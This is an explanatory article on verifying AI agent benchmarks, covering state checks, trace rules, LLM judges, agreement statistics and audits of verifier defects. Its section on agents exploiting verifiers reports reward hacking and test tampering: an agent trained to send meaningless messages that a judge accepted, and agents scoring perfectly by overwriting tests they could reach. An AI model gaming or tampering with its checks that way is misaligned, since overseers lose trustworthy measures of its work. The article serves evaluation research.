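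By default, LiveMCPBench has a language model write new criteria for each task on every run, and another model call applies them. The auditors ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with the roughly 4.7 points expected if every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing (√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95)). If some tasks were consistently easy and others consistently hard, the expected figure should be smaller still. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so the judge isn't responsible for all of this spread. Grading a fixed set of traces repeatedly would isolate the judge's share.

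### What only the trace can show

Some requirements can't be checked from the final state. A customer-service agent may have to get consent before it issues a refund, but the database looks the same whether or not the customer agreed first. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent read a private file without permission or guessed an answer instead of looking it up.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found such problems in airline customer service. An LLM judge flagged 32 runs by GPT-5 that had received full marks, and the researchers confirmed a real fault in 30 of them. In some, the agent offered compensation that the policy didn't allow or misstated the cancellation rules. The researchers reviewed only flagged runs, so we don't know how many faults the judge missed.

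A state check can also fail to distinguish inaction from success. In one τ²-bench run from the audit, a customer asked to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool. The run passed because the benchmark expected an unchanged database and had no explicit check for the return.

A benchmark needs a complete log to detect forbidden reads. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) records every tool call, resource access, message between components and state change, and keeps copies of the environment from before and after the run. The agents can't alter these records, and they can't see the criteria until the run ends. Such logs are stronger evidence than the agent's own account of what it did, although both may appear in the same trace.

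A trace can also show where a long run went wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people label which part of the task each step was for, whether that part was possible at the time and whether the step made progress. These labels are expensive, so the benchmark also tests whether LLM judges can produce them.

### Rules over traces

Code can check some of these requirements without a judge. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about tool calls. It builds on linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. One example is

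G(search → F cite)

This rule requires a citation at some point after every search. It allows any number of other calls in between, so it constrains the agent much less than a reference sequence does.

A procedure is a list of rules, each with a weight that reflects its importance. The compliance score of a run is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez used this score to test seven models on tasks with prescribed steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs, but its average compliance was 0.74, mainly because it made calls in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance of 0.87 but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether a benchmark measures correct answers or compliance.

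Another rule tests whether an answer has support in the trace. Every file path, identifier and number in the answer must appear in some tool result:

∀*e* ∈ entities(answer): *e* ∈ entities(tool results)

Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 public Python projects. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed the rule. The researchers suggest that large models often answer from memory. Consistent with this, the models as a group answered 52% of questions correctly for popular projects and 24% for little-known ones, although the projects also differed in size and complexity.

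An agent that refuses to answer passes under this rule, because its reply contains no names to check. When the researchers told the larger models to answer only from evidence, most of the extra passes were refusals.

They also compared the rule with an LLM judge that had the full trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but both rejected most answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance,

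κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so the agreement expected by chance is *pₑ* = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754, and κ ≈ 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't fit this explanation. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the rule, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of answers. They actually agreed on 77.6%, which means that only about 2.5% of answers passed both and that the judge accepted more answers that broke the rule than followed it. At least one of the two is therefore a poor measure of support for individual answers, though both classed most answers as unsupported.

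Rules also take expertise to write, and a mistaken rule will penalise good runs every time. Rules suit tool calls better than conversation. "Verify the customer's identity before calling the refund tool" is easy to check if verification is itself a tool call. A rule that requires the customer's consent is harder to check if the consent comes in a chat message, because the benchmark needs some way to interpret replies like "fine, go ahead".

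### Letting the state decide first

Several designs from 2026 combine the methods. Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that accompanies the audit of the other four, runs coded checks on the state after every turn, which might test whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as the clarity of the agent's confirmation only if the agent passes all the required checks, so the judge can't overturn a failed check.

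Veritas, an unrelated system by Zhang and colleagues, has a coding agent write a verifier for each task from the instructions and the starting state, without seeing the solution. The verifier compares the state before and after the run wherever that can settle a requirement, and uses the trace only for what the state can't show. For a refund, it would check the database to see whether the payment went through, and the messages to see whether the customer had confirmed it first.

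This ranking exists because an agent can write anything in its messages. In one τ²-bench task, a verifier written without Veritas's instructions accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database contained no record of an identity check. The verifier written with Veritas rejected the run.

Chuang and colleagues propose a proxy state, inferred by a language model, that the verifier can use when no database exists. In their system, language models also simulate the customer and the tools. The model that infers the state rereads the whole history after each tool call, so an early mistake doesn't automatically carry over into later states. The proxy state changes only if a tool reports that a write action succeeded. At the end, an LLM judge compares the proxy state and the conversation with the expected outcome.

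In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts simple facts from the trace, and a logic solver applies the rules to them. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March and a flight that arrives on the 16th. The model only has to extract the dates and prices, and the solver finds the broken rule. This design addresses the weakness that *Claw-Eval* found in judges that apply rules themselves, but an incorrectly extracted date would still produce a wrong verdict.

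The measured results are hard to compare because each study used a different standard of correctness:

| Design | Date | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Veritas | July 2026 | Expert verdicts on 420 runs | 95.5% agreement |
| Veritas, on τ²-bench | November 2026 | The benchmark's own verdicts on 166 attempts | κ = 0.79 |
| Proxy state | February 2026 | Two experts on 50 conversations | Judge and both experts agreed on 82.7% |
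| FormalJudge | February 2026 | Majority verdict of three language models | 16.6% average improvement over LLM judges |

In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas failed a run that the experts passed. The absence of false passes is encouraging, but the experts failed only 55 of the 420 runs, so a false-pass rate of about 5% could easily have gone unnoticed. A verifier that passed every run would have matched the experts 87% of the time. The judge failed only two of the 348 runs that passed the coded checks, so the result is mostly evidence for the coded checks.

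Veritas's score measures agreement with τ²-bench's official verifier, not with people, though Zhang and colleagues first removed tasks and attempts where that verifier looked unreliable. They had also used these tasks to develop Veritas. Removing the instructions about evidence lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.73. Removing the general advice on writing verifiers, such as accepting correct work that takes an unexpected form, lowered it to 0.25. Ranking the evidence seems to have helped, but avoiding needlessly strict checks mattered much more.

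Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with people more than 90% of the time, which matches the average of three measures, two of them about invented facts in the simulation. On the main question, whether the agent completed the user's goal, agreement was 82.7%. A conversation counts as a disagreement even if only the two experts differed, so this figure understates how often the judge agreed with each expert. In a separate check, people found 92% of 50 inferred states correct.

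When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, the five agents' scores fell by 5 to 12 points, but their order stayed the same. A proxy state may therefore be good enough to rank agents during development, but the scores depend heavily on the judge. If a real database is available, there is little reason to infer its contents instead of checking them directly.

FormalJudge's result is the weakest evidence of accuracy, because it was measured against the judgments of other language models with access to the full traces. A mistake those models share would count as correct.

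### Work without a single correct result

A good market report or logo design can take many forms, so no reference state can cover every acceptable version. Coded checks can still confirm that a report's file opens, that it has the requested sections and that its figures match the source data, but they can't determine whether its argument is convincing.

For the rest, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an LLM judge scores one at a time. Specific criteria leave less room for interpretation, so "compares prices for all three competitors" is easier to score consistently than "thorough analysis". The criteria should also stay the same for every agent and every run, unlike LiveMCPBench's automatically generated ones.

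Human evaluators can compare an agent's work with a professional's without listing everything that makes the work good. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. They can credit an original design that nobody thought to include in a rubric. The standard still depends on which professional's work they use for comparison.

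A language model can make such comparisons too, but its choice may depend on the order of the two pieces of work. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues test each pair of written responses in both orders and count a verdict as correct only if it matches the human preference both times.

The main obstacle to human grading is the time it takes. The experts who audited the four tool-calling benchmarks spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. At that rate, grading one model's three attempts at all 1,120 Gaia2 scenarios would take about 600 hours. Long reports and designs would probably take longer to grade, so a benchmark of them has to use fewer tasks or rely on an LLM judge for most of them, with people checking a sample.

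## How verifiers go wrong and how they are tested

A verifier that checks the state can still give the wrong verdict. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to test. Outcome validity means that a run passes if and only if the agent completed the task.

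Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. The faults included more than WebArena's loose string matching. KernelBench, for example, tests programs for graphics chips by running them on random numbers. One function it uses is max(*x* − 2, 0), so if the random numbers are all below 2, a program that always returns 0 looks correct. The inputs also never varied in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that gaps in the tests raised the share of programs graded as correct by 31 percentage points.

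A check on the state can also look for the wrong thing. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications. It counted one type of attack as a success if a certain command appeared in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running, which inflated scores by 32.5 points.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, find the rule and refuse. The right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent also produces by doing nothing.

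A check that compares final database states can pass an agent that did nothing. It passes a run if the database ends in the same state as it does after the reference solution. When the reference solution changes nothing, the check passes every run that changes nothing, whether the agent refused for the right reason, crashed or never started.

According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Measuring consistency usually widens the gap, because the inactive agent's pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed, stays at 38% as *k* grows, while a real agent's usually falls.

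The no-change tasks still have some value, because an agent that wrongly grants a refund changes the database and fails. But they make scores hard to interpret. If an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks and passes every task that an inactive agent would pass, it has passed only about 35% of the others (22/62 ≈ 0.35).

The easiest response is to run an inactive agent and publish its score next to the others. Nine of the ten audited benchmarks had not done this with any trivial agent. Publishing the score only exposes the problem. To fix it, a designer can require evidence of a proper refusal, such as a message telling the customer that the ticket is non-refundable, or a trace showing that the agent looked up the booking. The designer can also pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, such as the same change to a flexible ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly,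 so that an inactive agent would fail every pair.

Gaia2 fails an agent that does nothing. Every turn in a recorded solution ends with a message to the user, which counts as a write action, and an idle agent has sent no message to match it.

τ²-bench still had the fault in 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested its official verifier on 146 airline and banking tasks and found 24 airline tasks where the reference solution changes nothing. In 23 of these, the verifier didn't look for any required information in the agent's messages either, so an inactive run got full marks.

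On 33 other tasks, the verifier rejected a run in which the agent did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, a copy of the reference solution with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks, so an agent that forgot a step would have had an almost even chance of passing.

### Correct work that fails

A false fail is easy to overlook because it looks like the agent's fault. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded such mistakes while building ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents repair scientific software that no longer runs, or write programs such as circuit simulators and accounting systems from a specification. Hidden verifiers then run the software and check its results.

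The researchers found 28 defects in their verifiers, including 24 false fails and two false passes. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

Some tasks required more accuracy than the prescribed method could deliver. The researchers had tested each verifier by running their own reference program through it, but this couldn't reveal the problem because the same program had produced the expected answers. They added an "achievability probe", which solved every case using exactly the method the specification prescribed and measured the remaining error. The probe found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet, and the researchers deleted one case.

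Other defects were found because several models made the same apparent mistake. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference value, which differed, was right. The code that produced the reference had repaired the shape's self-crossing outline before measuring it and the grading code had not, so they measured different shapes.

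One of the false passes came from a rule that a program needed to get only 90% of the test cases right. Each case was a circuit design, and the verifier could prove whether the agent's version was equivalent to the original, so there was no need for a threshold that makes sense for numerical accuracy. With 13 designs, 12 were enough for full marks, even if the last was provably wrong.

The other false pass was in a fluid-dynamics task, where the verifier accepted the error value the program reported instead of calculating it. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could get full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. The researchers had cited scores on this task as evidence that models had written genuine solvers, and they withdrew the claim. The three strongest models had written solvers, but a program could get full marks without one.

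The record contains 12 times as many false fails as false passes, but this is weak evidence that false fails are more common. Most of the signals that Liu and colleagues describe, such as several models failing in the same way, come from failed runs, so people rarely have a reason to check a false pass.

### Defects in six official verifiers

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether verifiers would accept work that the team had deliberately damaged. They counted a defect only if they had run an example of it against the real verifier.

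| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 tasks accept a near-miss, or have a database check that accepts an inactive run |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference fix with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
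| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a damaged output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a damaged output |

The table's defect rates for the last two benchmarks are too low. On half of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution didn't pass or the environment didn't work on the researchers' machines, which left 33 tasks to test. Six of those 33 were defective, so the rate is 18% rather than the 9% in the table. For Terminal-Bench-Science, it is three out of 39, or 8%.

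Agents' Last Exam and DeepSWE use coded checks, so their defects don't come from an unreliable judge. One task in Agents' Last Exam asks the agent to process customers' transactions. Its verifier compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers were the strongest that Zhang and colleagues examined, yet they accepted an incomplete fix in a third of its tasks.

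MCP-Atlas uses one LLM judge for all 500 tasks, which is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the reference. The judge rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40, although one line of code could have applied this rule without error.

### Agents that exploit a verifier

Defects in a verifier do more harm when an agent trains against it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the verifier sometimes passes bad work, the model can learn to produce it.

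*ARE* reported in 2025 that an agent learned during training to send meaningless messages that the LLM judge in an early version of the ARE Verifier accepted as correct. This happened in Search scenarios, where the only write action is the message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. Adding a check on message style stopped the exploit.

The finished verifier's near-perfect precision on 450 hand-labelled runs doesn't rule out further exploits. If one ordinary run in 1,000 contained an exploit, there would be a 64% chance that none of the 450 runs contained it (0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). But a model that trains for hundreds of thousands of runs would come across it repeatedly and get a reward each time.

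Agents can also tamper with a verifier if they can reach it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests where the agent could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026, perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify and based the scores on the output without checking it. A designer can prevent this by moving the agent's finished work to a clean environment before running the tests.

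### Tests for verifiers

The quickest way to test a verifier is to alter a reference solution so that the right verdict is known in advance. In the dentist example, the verifier should still pass a solution that swaps the two calendar changes, but fail one that moves the appointment to Thursday. Froger and colleagues tested the ARE Verifier this way during development. They point out that such tests catch only the errors a designer has thought of, and that altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. So they also labelled real runs by hand, which takes much longer.

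Zhang and colleagues built a stricter procedure from tests of this kind. For each task they assembled a set of test runs, including the reference solution, an inactive run and partly finished or damaged versions. They then applied up to five "gates" before trusting the official verdicts:

1. The verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test runs and rejects others.
3. If the researchers delete one check from the verifier, the verdict on at least one test run changes.
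4. A person reviews every verdict that contradicts the expected one and decides whether the test run or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The third gate tests the test runs themselves. Suppose a verifier checks the amount of a payment, and deleting that check changes no verdicts. Then no test run contains a wrong amount that only this check would catch, so the check could be broken without anyone noticing.

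On τ²-bench, 89 of the 146 tasks passed. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 passed, and the other two failed because their verdicts changed between repetitions. The researchers used only the first, second and fourth gates on Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, so the results for those benchmarks are less certain. Even when a task passes all five gates, its verifier has been shown to work only on the runs the researchers constructed, and an agent may fail in a way they did not anticipate.

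### A worked example of Cohen's kappa

Once researchers have labels they trust, they can measure how well another verifier agrees with them. Simple agreement can be misleading when most runs fail, so Zhang and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *p*ᵥ is the share of runs that the verifier passes and *p*ₗ the share that the labels pass, the agreement expected by chance is

*pₑ* = *p*ᵥ*p*ₗ + (1 − *p*ᵥ)(1 − *p*ₗ).

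Imagine 100 runs, of which 30 are correct. A verifier that fails every run agrees with the labels 70% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 70%, so its κ is 0. A better verifier passes 24 of the 30 correct runs and 4 of the 70 wrong ones. It agrees with the labels on 90 runs and passes 28% of them, so

*pₑ* = 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.588

κ = (0.90 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.76

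A verifier can also crash and give no verdict. The paper's main measure, κ\*, counts every missing verdict as a mistake. If the better verifier crashed on ten of the wrong runs that it would otherwise have marked as failures, agreement would drop to 80% and κ\* to about 0.56.

### Verifiers that models write

The researchers used κ\* to test verifiers that coding agents had written without seeing the solutions. They compared their system, Veritas, with seven ordinary scaffolds, all running the same model, GLM-5.2.

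| Benchmark | κ\* for Veritas | κ\* for the best other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are the better guide to how Veritas would do on a new benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues developed its methods on tasks from the first two. Its lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. Two runs of the Claude Code scaffold differed by 0.08 on τ²-bench, more than Veritas's lead there. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own scaffold beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

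Missing verdicts explain some of the low scores. On Terminal-Bench, a scaffold called pi had the highest agreement of all on the runs it judged (κ = 0.67), but it returned no verdict on 67 of 189 runs, and its κ\* was only 0.05.

Veritas rarely had this problem, and its errors on Terminal-Bench were mostly false fails. Its verifiers rejected 97% of inactive runs and 89% of the cut-short or damaged ones, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers more often pass work that should fail, so replacing one with a generated verifier could lower every agent's score without any change in the agents. Veritas may also be right in some of the cases where the two disagree, because κ\* penalises a generated verifier for correctly rejecting work that a lenient official one accepts.

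### Errors in audits

Auditors can mislabel their own test runs. Zhang and colleagues made 133 runs on Terminal-Bench by cutting or damaging a reference solution. The official verifiers accepted 44 of them, but 34 of those still met every requirement of the task. In some, the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. Without the fourth gate, the audit would have reported 44 false passes instead of ten. Similarly, DeepSWE's reference fixes still got full marks on 50 tasks after one line was removed, but on at least 18 of these the line was a comment or documentation.

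Language models that search for defects tend to exaggerate. One model examined the verifiers of Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each report, rejecting it if there was any doubt, and 158 survived. The researchers tested 70 of these by running examples and confirmed 36. Of the other 34, two were wrong and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' machines. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or overstated a real problem, and only 4% relied on invented numbers or misread code.

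The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has inconsistencies of its own. The paper treats the fact that an agent can pass τ-bench tasks by doing nothing as a failure of task validity, since the agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules. Yet the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity, because the detailed assessment counts the fault under outcome validity instead. If the fault counted under both, eight of the ten benchmarks would fall short on task validity, rather than seven.

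Their suggested correction for wrong reference answers is a more serious problem. The example is BIRD, in which agents write database queries and 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. If *e* is this error rate and *p*₀ the measured score, Zhu and colleagues estimate the true score as

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀.

For an agent that does nothing and scores 0%, the published formula gives a true score of 11.65%, which is impossible. The formula holds only if wrong verdicts are as common among failed runs as among passed ones, which isn't the case here. A wrong reference query mostly causes correct answers to be marked wrong, so the correction should raise scores in proportion, to about *p*₀ / (1 − *e*), unless agents often make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references. For a measured score of 60%, the published formula gives 58%, while *p*₀ / (1 − *e*) gives 68%.

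An audit's software can also fail silently. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe errors they found in their own small study of five safety benchmarks and two models. They altered the benchmarks' questions and measured how much the scores changed. On two benchmarks, one type of alteration never reached the model because the scoring code built its own version of each question and ignored the change. Anyone who saw only the results would have concluded that the alteration made no difference. The same could happen in an audit of agents if a damaged run never reached the verifier.

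While fixing this fault, they introduced another. The new scoring code checked only the 50 most likely next tokens, and for most questions in one benchmark neither possible answer was among them. The code then defaulted to the same answer every time, so rewording a question appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers. They recommend that auditors publish every error they find, along with the misleading result it produced, how they discovered it and how much the fix changed the numbers.
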